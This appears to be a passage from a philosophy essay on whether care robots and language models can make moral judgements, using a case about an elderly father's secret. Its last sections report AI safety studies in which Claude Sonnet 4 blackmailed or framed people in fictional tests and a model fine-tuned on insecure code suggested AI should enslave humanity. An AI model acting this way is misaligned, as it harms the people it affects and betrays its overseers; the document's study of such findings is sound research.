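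Current models seem to handle this sort of disagreement poorly. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgements with people's on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models agreed with people when most people agreed, but when people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values in their explanations. Prompting them to consider more values reduced the gap substantially.

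If people were evenly split on whether to keep the father's secret, a robot that confidently gave one answer would mislead him about how reasonable his daughter's objection was. With better prompting, it could tell him that people are divided and give the best reasons on each side, but it would still have to decide whether to ring his daughter.

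## The objection that moral judgement cannot be written as rules

The robot's designers might prefer to write down exactly when it should ring the daughter. The family could read such a rulebook in advance, and its verdicts wouldn't change because someone had relabelled the options, as a language model's may. Many philosophers think no such rulebook could be good enough, because they hold that no finite set of general rules yields the right verdict in every case. This thesis is called *uncodifiability*.

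### McDowell's argument

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) gave the classic modern argument that moral judgement cannot be written as rules. He starts with a person who reliably acts kindly and asks what she knows.

1. A kind person reliably recognises what a situation requires of her.
2. If this ability consisted in knowing a code, each of her judgements would follow from a general principle and the facts of the case.
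3. However subtle the code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would strike her as wrong.
4. She need not have changed her mind in these cases. The code may have failed to capture what she thought all along.
5. So her ability doesn't consist in knowing a code.

Without step 4, a defender of codes could say that the code was accurate when she wrote it and that her views have since changed. Suppose the designers' rule is that the robot must keep a clear-headed patient's secrets unless his life is in danger. A month later, the father asks it not to tell his daughter that he is sending his savings to a man who phoned claiming to be from the bank. His life isn't in danger, so under the rule the robot keeps quiet. The designers would probably say they never meant that. They value his privacy as much as before, and they would have given the same answer about fraud on the day they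 wrote the rule, if anyone had asked.

For step 3, McDowell draws on Aristotle, who thought that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. One source of trouble is that concerns conflict. Kindness usually means attending to people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that somebody else has a right, even if respecting it will upset someone. A kind person has to be able to tell when that is so, and McDowell thinks that no ranking of concerns written in advance could tell her in every predicament. (He doesn't claim that there is always one right answer, only that she should be able to see it when there is.)

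One might worry that a person who judges without a code is making it up as she goes along. McDowell replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000. Then he writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is carrying on as before. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fitted both the teacher's understanding of the instruction and his own. The teacher could give him another rule for interpreting the first one, but he might misunderstand that too. Even in arithmetic, then, a formula keeps people in step only because they already share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If arithmetic can depend on that shared sense and still be rational, so can moral judgement. (Whether a machine could acquire the shared sense is a separate dispute.)

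This answers the worry about rationality, but it doesn't support step 3. Adding 2 depends on a shared sense of sameness, yet it still has a good rule. McDowell says little more in defence of step 3 than that a complete code should seem implausible "to an unprejudiced eye". The failure of past codes is some evidence for step 3, but anyone who hopes to write a better code will want a reason to think the failures must continue.

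### Histories that do not repeat

Graff relies on the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Stuart Hampshire, who each gave a reason why moral judgement cannot be written as rules. Nussbaum argued that a rule can mention only features that could occur again, but some of what matters between people cannot. A good friend cares about someone partly for traits that others might share, such as generosity, but she also cares about their history together and about her friend as a person nobody could replace.

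The idea that every relationship is morally unique seems to conflict with the demand to treat like cases alike. If no two cases are alike, the demand never applies. If a robot kept one father's secret and revealed another's, its designers could always reply that the families were different.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. The father's quarrel with his daughter happened only once, but another family could in principle have one just like it. If the two families were also alike in every other way, different verdicts would be very hard to defend. Most philosophers accept the general principle, called *supervenience*, that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Consistency then requires anyone who treats two families differently to point to a difference that matters, but not to list all such differences beforehand.

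The part of her situation that really couldn't happen to anyone else is that this particular man is her father. But a rule such as "people owe special care to their own parents" covers that, because "their own parents" refers to different people depending on who is following the rule. Nussbaum could answer that a daughter who visits only because of the rule isn't treating her father as irreplaceable. That seems right, but it concerns her motives, not whether she should visit.

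A history may be too detailed for any rule to have anticipated, even if it could in principle recur. This is a better argument against rules than uniqueness, which alone doesn't rule them out, and it is closer to Hampshire's reason. He thought that no description in general terms could include every feature of a situation, and he called this the "inexhaustibility of description".

Hampshire was probably right that nobody can describe a situation completely, but this counts against rules only if the features that matter to the verdict are also too varied to list. Nobody could finish describing the father's kitchen, for example, and almost nothing in it affects the verdict. Graff doesn't endorse Hampshire's general claim, but thinks the narrower claim about the features that matter is plausible because human relationships take so many forms. The father's case supports Graff, because the facts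 that could change the verdict included the father's breakfasts and a brochure, which few designers would have thought to mention in a rule.

### Dancy's stronger claim

Rules can still be useful even if moral judgement can't be codified. Nussbaum allowed them a limited use, and Graff accepts that people may rely on them if they can also judge whether and how a rule applies. Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of *moral particularism*, goes further and holds that moral thought doesn't depend on having a suitable supply of principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he calls principles "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need and that might even lead her astray.

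Dancy's main argument is *holism* about reasons, the view that a fact which is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but can count in its favour if the aim is to protest against a bad law. The daughter's nightly phone calls would normally be a reason to trust her with the news. If she were ringing to collect evidence that her father can't live alone, the same calls would be a reason to tell her less.

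These examples are convincing, but they don't show that rules must fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) sets out a reply by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend principles. They point out that context might change reasons in ways that themselves follow rules. "Believe that things are the colour they look, unless you have taken the drug" is a rule. Lechler, who discusses the particularists' view of reasons, gives a formula in which context matters in a much stranger way:

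$$t^*(X,C) = \begin{cases} r_1(X,C) + r_2(X,C) - 500 & \text{if } r_1(X,C) = 10 \\ r_1(X,C) + r_2(X,C) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the strengths of two reasons for doing $X$ in circumstances $C$, and $t^*$ is the total reason for doing it. If $r_2$ is 5, then $t^*$ is 14 when $r_1$ is 9, but −485 when $r_1$ is 10. No sensible person weighs reasons like that, yet a computer could easily apply the formula.

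Holism also fits badly with Nussbaum's argument. Under holism, the same fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another, which is possible only if facts can repeat across cases.

Richard Holton has defended a position between Dancy's and his opponents': each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Robot designers have most reason to worry about this version, because they could find a good rule for the tablet and another for the fraud and still never finish writing rules.

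### The robot's rulebook

Graff applies uncodifiability to machines with top-down designs, which follow rules of the form

$$F_1, \ldots, F_n \rightarrow A$$

where each $F$ is a type of morally relevant feature and $A$ is an action. One of Graff's examples is a rule that if a patient refuses a medicine, and going without it would raise his risk of a lethal disease, the robot alerts his family. The features have to be general types, because otherwise a finite rulebook couldn't cover new situations. The robot also has to detect them for itself in what it sees and hears. If people do that for it, as they did when they scored cases for the Andersons' program, they have already done much of the moral work.

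Under Graff's rule, the robot would ring the daughter on the first morning. Whether it should depends on details that the rule leaves out. The designers could add a condition that the family must be "appropriately concerned" about his health. But a top-down robot would then need further rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through what they say, their tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other things. A daughter who rings every evening at seven might be loving or controlling, and a rule that counted phone calls would treat both cases the same.

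Medical ethicists often deal with vague principles by making them more specific. "Respect the patient's privacy" might become "respect his privacy unless his life is in danger", and then "unless his life is in danger and he doesn't understand the risk". Furlan defends uncodifiability, the view that moral judgement cannot be written as rules, against this method in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*. The method works well for situations the ethicists have already thought about. However, McDowell notes that any general formula will contain terms with hard cases of their own, and "danger" and "understand" both have many.

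Designers can now write "appropriately concerned" into a rule and have a language model decide whether the daughter qualifies. This is much better than counting phone calls, but it leaves most of the judgement to the model. Graff thinks hybrid machines combine the weaknesses of both designs. If the rules constrain the learned part, they may still omit something important, and if the learned part can overrule them, the machine is only as reliable as what it has learned.

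### Incomplete or only long

A defender of rules could accept all these examples and conclude that the rulebook has to be long. The number of possible cases is no obstacle by itself, since the rule "add 2" covers infinitely many. Rules fail only if the cases have no pattern that a finite set of rules could capture.

McKeever and Ridge argue that moral judgement must follow a pattern. People with practical wisdom judge new cases reliably. They could hardly do so unless a finite number of considerations matter and a finite number of circumstances change, in regular ways, how each consideration counts. If so, a complete set of moral principles exists, even if nobody can state them all.

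Critics reply that this exaggerates practical wisdom. A wise person may judge a wide range of cases well and still go wrong in one very different from any she has met. The reply is plausible, but it doesn't help McDowell much in an argument about machines, because if even wise people fail in very strange cases, a rulebook could match them without covering those cases.

So the arguments don't settle whether a complete rulebook could exist. The more immediate problem for the robot's designers is that they need the rules before the robot starts work. Forty features, each present or absent, can combine in more than a trillion ways. A good rule covers many combinations at once, but its author still has to foresee which features will change the effect of others. If the rulebook is too long to write, it can't help the father, even if it could exist in principle.

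### Rules compared with fallible people

A rulebook that leaves things out might still do better than people, who also make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research from other fields that compares rules with expert judgement, and much of it favours the rules. This research gives reason to doubt that a sensitive expert will always beat a crude checklist. It is weaker evidence about ethics, because the best-known comparisons concern predictions, which researchers can check against later events.

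Rules may also protect people from *special pleading*, which means unknowingly interpreting one's duties to suit oneself. The daughter is frightened and pays for the robot, so she might easily persuade herself that two missed tablets are an emergency. That would be harder if she and her father had already agreed on what counts as "danger". Dancy's remedy is to look again at the case as hard as one can. His opponents think this is unrealistic, and they seem to be right, since someone deceiving herself will probably see the same thing again.

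*Virtues and rules* describes attacks on "algorithmic" or "mechanical" rules as one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy. Most people who believe in moral rules expect to apply them with judgement, but a top-down machine can't, so the complaint is fairer when it is about machines.

Graff considers the objection that he is asking for perfection, since an imperfect rule-based machine might still count as morally competent, as imperfect people do, and might avoid some human biases. He replies that people can respond to correction in a way that such a machine can't. When someone acts badly, the people around her can point out what she overlooked, and the courts may step in if the offence is serious. People wouldn't trust her with important moral decisions if she were completely incapable of responding to such correction. But the designers of a rule-based machine can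 correct it only by adding rules, which fixes one fault without making the machine more sensitive to anything else.

This is a real disadvantage. After the phone call from the supposed bank, the designers could add an exception for fraud, but it wouldn't help when the father asked the robot to hide that a neighbour had been bullying him. A human carer who had learned from the first mistake would probably see the connection. Still, Graff overstates the contrast. People often learn narrow lessons too, and some new rules have broad effects. A duty to keep agreements, for example, would change the robot's verdicts in many other situations.

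Graff's answer also doesn't show that the machine would make more mistakes, or worse ones. Suppose a rule-based robot mishandled one refusal in a thousand and tired human carers mishandled one in fifty. Many families would choose the robot, even if it never learned from its errors.

Graff himself accepts rule-based machines where designers can list nearly all the features that might matter and state without exceptions how they matter. He suggests looking for such settings in public decisions, where personal relationships count for less. His example is disaster triage, in which medical staff decide whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone. Most countries already use checklists or decision trees for this, partly because people want the choice to be impersonal.

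Rules don't always suit public decisions. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay the money. Most had made innocent administrative mistakes. Several politicians and journalists partly blamed general checklists and algorithms for leaving officials too little freedom to consider individual cases. Graff adds that it is hard to write rules for telling an innocent mistake from a malicious one. But more lenient rules might also have prevented much of the harm, so the scandal is evidence against bad rules as well as rigid ones.

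### Codifiable and computable

Current language models are *neural networks*, programs made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. They don't depend on a list of moral rules, and some philosophers who reject such rules have welcomed networks for this reason. Dancy suggested in 1999 that networks might help to explain moral learning. In 2006, Marcello Guarini trained one on 60 college students' judgements about a set of moral cases, and it extended them to new cases with some accuracy. Graff agrees that networks are much more flexible than explicit rules, but he questions how anyone could know what they have learned, given that they don't share human life.

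A network is still a computer program with a finite number of connections, and it produces its answers by multiplying and adding numbers according to exact instructions. So it follows rules in one sense, but those rules are about arithmetic, not promises or privacy. Even the direction for loyalty that researchers found inside language models isn't a principle about when loyalty should give way.

It therefore helps to separate two claims about moral verdicts. One is that they are *codifiable*, meaning that they follow from a finite set of general moral principles that people could state and understand. The other is that they are *computable*, meaning that some finite program produces them, whether or not anyone can understand its steps.

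A task can be computable without being codifiable in this way. Software recognises individual faces, although nobody could write down a usable description of noses and chins that picks out one person in every photograph. A task can also be easy to state but not computable, such as Turing's problem of deciding whether any given program will stop. Some moral principles are also much easier to state than to apply. Nobody can fully apply "Do whatever produces the most happiness", for example, because nobody can trace all the consequences of even a phone call.

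People sometimes move without noticing from the claim that morality isn't an algorithm to the claim that nobody could program it into a computer, even in principle. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes critics who make both claims when objecting to theories with a single moral principle. The arguments in this section support at most the first claim. McDowell's exceptions, Nussbaum's friendships and Hampshire's endless descriptions all count against general principles that people write down, but none of them shows that no program could reach the right verdicts. Uncodifiability is therefore a strong objection to a robot that works through a list of reasons for ringing the daughter, but a weak one to a robot that runs a trained network.

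Supervenience, the claim that the non-moral facts fix the moral ones, doesn't guarantee that a computer could work out moral verdicts. It implies that, in principle, a gigantic table could pair every possible situation with its verdict. Philosophers on both sides refuse to call such a table a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. A computer wouldn't need the explanation, but it would need a finite program that reproduces the table, and there may be no such program.

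On Berker's reading, some particularists seem committed to the view that no finite expression captures how reasons combine to make an act right or wrong. A program is a finite expression, so if they mean this literally, no program could get every verdict right. But Dancy's examples don't establish anything so strong, since the drug and the protest are both easy to state. Berker also argues that the view undermines itself when particularists combine it with holism. They explain a reason as something that "counts in favour" of an act. If the same fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another, and nobody can say in finite terms how such facts add up, it is no longer clear what "counts in favour" means.

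McDowell's position doesn't rule out a program that reaches correct verdicts. He accepts that a physiological mechanism might explain why someone reliably continues a series of numbers correctly, but he doesn't think such a mechanism amounts to understanding. To show the difference, he imagines a person who correctly writes 1,002 and 1,004 after 1,000 but feels as though sheer habit has taken over from his reason, and the numbers no longer strike him as the way to go on.

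A critic could say that a trained network is at best in this man's position. That would be an objection to the network's moral competence, but its verdicts would still be as correct as the man's numbers. If brains are physical mechanisms that a computer could simulate, as many scientists assume, some program could in principle give the same verdicts as the kindest and wisest person alive, even though no set of rules captures what she knows. This doesn't mean that anyone has found that program, or that training a network on human writing would find it.

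## The objection that moral skill comes from living a human life

Even if some program could give the same verdicts as a kind and wise person, nobody knows how to write it by hand, so a machine would have to learn from examples. Some philosophers doubt that it could learn to judge correctly this way, because they think people acquire *moral sensitivity*, the practical skill of seeing which features of a situation matter morally and how, by growing up among other people. According to Graff, Nussbaum compared this skill to playing jazz, and Hampshire compared it to translating. People can be good at either without being able to explain how.

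### From rules to intuition

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, were well-known critics of the idea that experts think by following rules. Their 1991 paper, *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise*, describes five stages of learning a skill and applies them to ethics. The example of the driver below is theirs, and the carer is invented.

| Stage | Driver | Carer |
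|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear at a fixed speed | Reports every missed tablet |
| Advanced beginner | Changes gear when the engine sounds strained | Reports a missed tablet if the patient seems unwell |
| Competent | Works out that she is taking a bend too fast, then works out what to do | Decides that keeping the patient's trust comes first, then plans around that |
| Proficient | Senses that she is going too fast, then works out whether to brake | Sees that the patient is frightened, then works out what to say |
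| Expert | Lifts her foot without thinking about it | Says the right thing without working it out |

A competent driver has no rule for choosing a plan, so the result affects her emotionally. She is relieved if she takes the bend safely and shaken if she skids. The Dreyfuses think people become experts through many such experiences, provided they stop standing back to look for rules.

As evidence that experts don't need to analyse, they had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence that strong play doesn't require much conscious calculation, but Kaplan's brain might still have followed rules he wasn't aware of.

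In ethics, a child might start with the rule "never lie". When a killer asks where her friend is hiding, she tells him, and the friend dies. She deeply regrets this and changes the rule to "never lie unless the truth could seriously hurt someone", but that rule eventually fails too. With enough experience, she tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without consulting a rule.

The Dreyfuses conclude that principled ethics belongs to beginners, whereas Kohlberg placed it at the highest stage of moral development. The men who scored highest on his scale tended to say that Heinz should steal the drug his dying wife needs because life matters more than property. The psychologist Carol Gilligan described a girl called Amy, who thought instead about how Heinz, his wife and the druggist would get on afterwards, and wanted them to talk. Answers like hers count as immature on Kohlberg's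 scale. The Dreyfuses see them as more like an expert's, because an expert who is unsure looks for more information until one course of action stands out.

On the Dreyfuses' account, experts deliberate by questioning their first impressions and talking to people who see the case differently. They fall back on principles only in a situation unlike any they have met, and the Dreyfuses expect the results to be crude.

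All this depends on ethics being a skill like driving, which the Dreyfuses assume and don't prove. If they are right, a robot with a rulebook is stuck at the first stage. But a trained network doesn't consult stated rules either, so their account doesn't obviously count against it. What it might lack are two things they say every learner needs: a tendency to find the same situations alike as experts do, and satisfaction or regret at how things turn out. (Whether regret has to be felt is a separate dispute.)

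### How an expert knows she is right

The Dreyfuses admit that ethical skill has no test like the one for driving, where someone who misjudges a bend ends up in a ditch. They define success in ethics as doing what accepted moral experts do and approve of, and they call this definition circular, but not viciously so.

Judging moral skill by the approval of accepted experts seems viciously circular if those experts are bad. A carer who trained in a home where everyone bullied the patients might bully them fluently and win her colleagues' approval. Selinger and Crease object in *Dreyfus on expertise* that Hubert Dreyfus assumes experts lose their prejudices and hidden agendas during training, when they may have become more practised at acting on them.

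Musschenga (2009), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Expertise and Moral Reasoning*, adds that intuition is only as good as the feedback that shaped it. He draws on the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who distinguished *kind* learning environments, where people get accurate and timely feedback, from *wicked* ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. People in wicked environments can become very confident in bad judgements. If the carer rings the daughter and the father never complains, the carer may conclude that she was right, without finding out that he now hides his tablets or what would have happened if she had kept quiet. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that expertise in hospital ethics is possible but acknowledges that hospital ethicists have trouble getting adequate feedback on their advice.

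Musschenga also cites evidence that irrelevant things sway moral intuitions. In one experiment, people hypnotised to feel a pang of disgust at the word "take" or "often" condemned the behaviour in a story more strongly if the word appeared in it. In another, people's answers to trolley problems depended on whether the options mentioned deaths or lives saved. Wording can therefore change people's moral verdicts as well as those of language models.

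Musschenga also argues that moral experts must be able to justify their judgments. If the daughter discovers that the carer kept her father's secret, "it felt right" won't satisfy her, nor will it help a hospital committee agree on a policy. Musschenga complains that the Dreyfuses treat experts as if they worked alone, which is a little unfair, since they describe experts explaining to each other how they came to see a case. But explaining how one came to see a case is different from giving a reason that should persuade someone else, and the Dreyfuses themselves say that anyone who wants to justify an action as right must resort to universal principles.

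These criticisms weaken the case for preferring human intuition to a machine's, because a long human life doesn't guarantee good moral intuitions if nobody can check them against results. But the criticisms don't show that a machine would do better. It would have the same trouble getting feedback, and it would usually learn from the people whose intuitions are in doubt.

### Examples that fit more than one pattern

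Graff's argument concerns machines that learn from examples, which he calls bottom-up. It starts from Wittgenstein's pupil, who was told to keep adding 2 but wrote 1,004 after 1,000 and thought he was carrying on as before. Any finite set of examples fits many patterns, and the examples alone don't determine which one to continue.

Suppose the robot's designers train it on these invented cases, in all of which the danger is small.

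| Patient | Understands what he or she is refusing? | Knows what day it is? | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retired teacher who dislikes her sleeping pills | Yes | Yes | Keep quiet |
| A man who thinks his tablets are sweets | No | No | Call the family |
| A man whose painkillers make him drowsy | Yes | Yes | Keep quiet |
| A woman who thinks her late husband is bringing her tablets | No | No | Call the family |

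The designers want the robot to learn to keep a patient's secret if the patient understands what he is refusing. But the verdicts it is trained on fit "keep the secret if the patient knows what day it is" equally well, so a robot could learn either rule and score perfectly in training. The father can explain what his heart tablet is for and what may happen without it, but this morning he thinks it is Thursday when it is Tuesday. A robot that learned the second rule would ring his daughter, although the designers want it to keep quiet.

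The designers could add a case in which a patient understands his treatment but has lost track of the date. That would rule out this mistake, but they would have to think of the case first, and many other mistakes would remain possible. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 cases. Even if experts settled 1,000 of them, there would be $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, ways to assign the two verdicts to the other 24.

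People face the same problem, yet they usually continue a pattern in the same way. Wittgenstein thought this was because they share a *form of life*, the human reactions and practices that rules and examples depend on to make sense. The philosopher Stanley Cavell described it as sharing a sense of humour and a sense of what is outrageous, what is similar to what, and what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. Some of this is biological, such as looking where someone points, and the rest comes from upbringing.

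Graff thinks that moral teaching depends on this background. An adult who tells a child off calls the act wrong, but she also asks how the child would feel if someone did that to him, compares it with something he already knows about, and uses a certain tone of voice. A network gets only a label such as "wrong", or perhaps a number for how wrong the act is, so it may miss the point of the example.

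He illustrates this with a care robot that learns to step in when a forgetful patient on a gluten-free diet orders bread. The robot is meant to protect him from gluten, but it may have learned to object to anything that looks like bread. If so, when a shop starts selling gluten-free loaves, the robot will stop him from buying those too. Image classifiers have made stranger mistakes. In 2013, researchers showed that changes to a photograph too small to matter to a person could make a network misclassify it. In a later example, a network misclassified an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

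Graff argues that people couldn't be confident that a network would reach the right verdicts, though he doesn't conclude that it never could. People can listen to a human carer's reasons and notice how she gives them, and these signs are informative because she shares their form of life. They can judge a machine only by its record, and a good record is consistent with more than one pattern.

More training examples have largely solved image recognition, but Graff thinks morality is harder for two reasons. First, a photograph contains everything a classifier needs, while a moral situation also includes sounds, gestures and years of shared memories, such as the father's three months in the nursing home. Second, social life keeps changing, so the robot will meet situations unlike any in its training. When people first started flying drones near each other's houses, most people could tell when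 the drones mattered morally. Graff sees no reason to expect the same of a network that had never encountered a drone.

### Practical wisdom as a power

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons start from Aristotle's distinction between good habits and *practical wisdom* (*phronesis*), the capacity to judge well what to do in particular circumstances. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could reach "nice teenager level", meaning that it would behave well in routine situations. But they argue that no machine could tell, as a wise adult can, when to break a rule and what to do instead.

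These critics say the rule for acting wisely is short: do what the wise person would do. Their objection is that only someone who is already wise can use it. They hold that no regular pattern can describe how people exercise practical wisdom, whereas a trained machine can only act on patterns in its training data or on rules that someone gave it.

Groff and Symons give the example of a man who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, but could fulfil a lifelong wish to hear his favourite band if he stayed away overnight. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, while a wise adult can see that this promise may give way. Another example is the painter Gauguin, who left his wife and children to paint in Tahiti. Groff and Symons ask how a machine could rank art against loyalty. If one set of training examples taught it respect for persons and another taught it fairness,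 it would seem to need a third set to learn which should take priority, and perhaps a fourth to rank the third against something else.

This objection works better as an argument about virtue than about verdicts. If practical wisdom is by definition something that no pattern can describe, a machine that works by patterns doesn't have it, but the machine might still give the same answers as a person who does. Groff and Symons say that, described purely as behaviour, practical wisdom means that an agent "reliably identifies the correct course of action", and they give no independent reason why a machine couldn't match that behaviour. They would need to show that correct actions have no pattern that a program could learn, and the arguments against moral rulebooks don't establish that.

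The threat of endless training sets isn't specific to machines. A wise person doesn't need a further principle to tell her when fairness should outweigh respect, because she judges the whole case. A network can also learn from whole cases in which the two conflict. It would need examples with good verdicts, and Gauguin's case would be a poor choice. Groff and Symons don't settle that case, so it is hard to see how they would show that a machine's answer to it was wrong.

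Their complaint about conformity is a better objection to the verdicts. They say that machine learning aims at outputs that are normal or probable given the training data, so a machine's verdicts will tend to match what most people think. A wise person sometimes has to disagree with nearly everyone. A language model will have been trained on many books by dissenters, but it would need a way to identify which dissenters were right.

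### Whether text can stand in for experience

Graff published his argument in 2024 but mostly had in mind networks that learn from labelled cases. Language models learn from novels, letters, advice columns and court judgements, which are much closer to what he says is missing. These texts are full of people scolding, forgiving and making excuses, usually with reasons, and they contain thousands of versions of the question "how would you feel if someone did that to you?"

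Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, ran an experiment much like one of Wittgenstein's thought experiments. They trained two copies of a small language model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

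Graff is right that the examples didn't settle how to treat new cases, but an explanation in ordinary writing did, at least for these simple values, and the model didn't need a human upbringing. The designers of the care robot could similarly explain that it should keep the secrets of patients who understand what they are refusing, and that a patient's knowing the date is at most a clue to that understanding.

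*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that reasons matter in a more serious setting. In fictional situations where Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue a goal unethically, for example by blackmailing someone or framing them for a crime, it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which an assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also talked about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which users faced a dilemma and the assistant gave them careful advice, worked equally well, even though the model was never the one who had to act.

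These results are strong evidence against the idea that a network can learn from nothing but bare labels, but weaker evidence about the case of the father. Almost everyone knows that blackmail is wrong, so the model mainly had to apply what it had read about ethics in a new setting. The robot has to make a close judgement about a secret. The examples with reasons may also have been better in other ways.

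*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) restates Wittgenstein's objection for language models. A machine can produce the right numbers without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where other people can correct you and ask you to justify yourself. Like McDowell's example of a man who writes the right numbers out of habit, this objection challenges whether the machine understands, but not whether its verdicts are correct.

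Language models can also take some part in such a practice. Graff wrote that nobody can ask a network to imagine a situation from another person's point of view, and that retraining it gives no sign that it has understood. People now do ask models this, and the models answer, but it is hard to tell how much the answers show. If models are the moral ventriloquists that Kasat and colleagues describe, a model's saying "I see your point" is little evidence that it does. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that models trained on moral argument, acting as their own judges, became more decisive but also easier to sway. A robot like that might give the father a firm answer and then change it as soon as his daughter objected.

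People also know things they don't bother to write down. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) argues that professional judgement lies partly in an organisation's routines and in unspoken experience, which people have to keep renewing, while a model learns from a fixed snapshot of data. The father's surgery may have a receptionist who always passes on messages about heart patients within the hour. Everyone there relies on her and no document mentions it, yet it affects how long the robot can safely wait. The robot could learn this by asking, or by working with the surgery for a few months, so it needs local experience here, but not necessarily a human life.

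The record also comes from millions of people who brought up their children differently, so it doesn't describe one form of life. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their judgements also match people's better in some languages than in others. If the robot gave one verdict when the father spoke English and another when he spoke Polish, reading about everyone's life would not have given it a settled view of his.

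### Skills that machines have already learned

The Dreyfuses chose chess and driving as examples of skills in which experts rely on intuition, and computers now do both. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mostly on calculating huge numbers of moves, so defenders of intuition could say that it played differently from human experts. That is harder to say of AlphaZero, which learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself. Its network evaluates a position without searching ahead, though the program also searches. Graff accepts that networks have learned to recognise images and produce language, two other skills that seem hard to reduce to rules.

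These successes show that a machine with no human upbringing can learn a skill that depends on intuition in people. They don't show that a machine can learn every such skill, since games have agreed results. Language is a closer comparison to morality, because people judge a sentence by a shared sense of what sounds right. But whether competent speakers accept a sentence more or less determines whether it is correct, whereas a whole society can be wrong about whom it is acceptable to mistreat.

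### Which predicted failures have happened

If machines outside the human form of life continue examples in their own way, some models should do well in training and then make mistakes no person would make, and researchers have found such models. Zewe, writing for MIT News, describes research showing that models can link a grammatical pattern to a topic. A model that has learned to answer "Where is Paris located?" might also answer "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" This is like the bread problem, because the model has learned the question's grammatical pattern instead of its meaning.

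Models can also favour the same options as people, but much more strongly. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites work by Takemoto (2024) on the Moral Machine's driverless-car dilemmas. Larger models agreed closely with people's overall preferences, but where people leaned towards one option, the models chose it almost every time. If 60% of families would want a call on the third day, a robot that decided this way would call almost every time.

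Models have failed to carry lessons over to new settings, as Graff expected. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude's blackmail largely to its safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered tasks where the model uses software tools on its own. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* would classify this as a wicked environment, because the model learned in situations that didn't match those in which it had to act. Correcting it with more examples of the same kind had a limited effect, as Graff also predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after it was trained on cases resembling the blackmail test, but in very different situations it still misbehaved much more often than later models that had learned from reasons and descriptions of good character.

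In the most striking failure, by contrast, a narrow lesson spread too far. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained models to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia (2026), the retrained GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity, which nobody had intended the examples to teach.

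Yet this way of continuing the pattern may not be alien. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a version of the experiment in which the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the wider bad behaviour largely disappeared. The model seems to have responded to what the examples implied about the person writing them. Someone who secretly puts flaws into other people's software is probably malicious, unlike someone who does it for a class. A person might draw the same conclusion, though she wouldn't usually become malicious herself.

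The evidence therefore supports Graff's warning that machines may generalise in ways their designers didn't intend. It doesn't support his explanation that they can't get the point of an example, because they sometimes miss the point but at other times find one that nobody wanted them to find.

Designers can test for both. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) agrees that a finite record of use doesn't fix a unique rule, so a high score on a fixed test doesn't establish that a model has the right concept. It proposes checking whether the model still applies the same concept when testers systematically extend it to new kinds of case. Testers could move the care robot from tablets to meals, money and visitors, and check whether it still asks if the patient understands his decision. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the verdicts of people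 and models and the grounds they give, and reports that the grounds diverge. If a robot kept the father's secret but cited the date as its reason, its designers would at least have a sign that its verdict rested on the wrong grounds.

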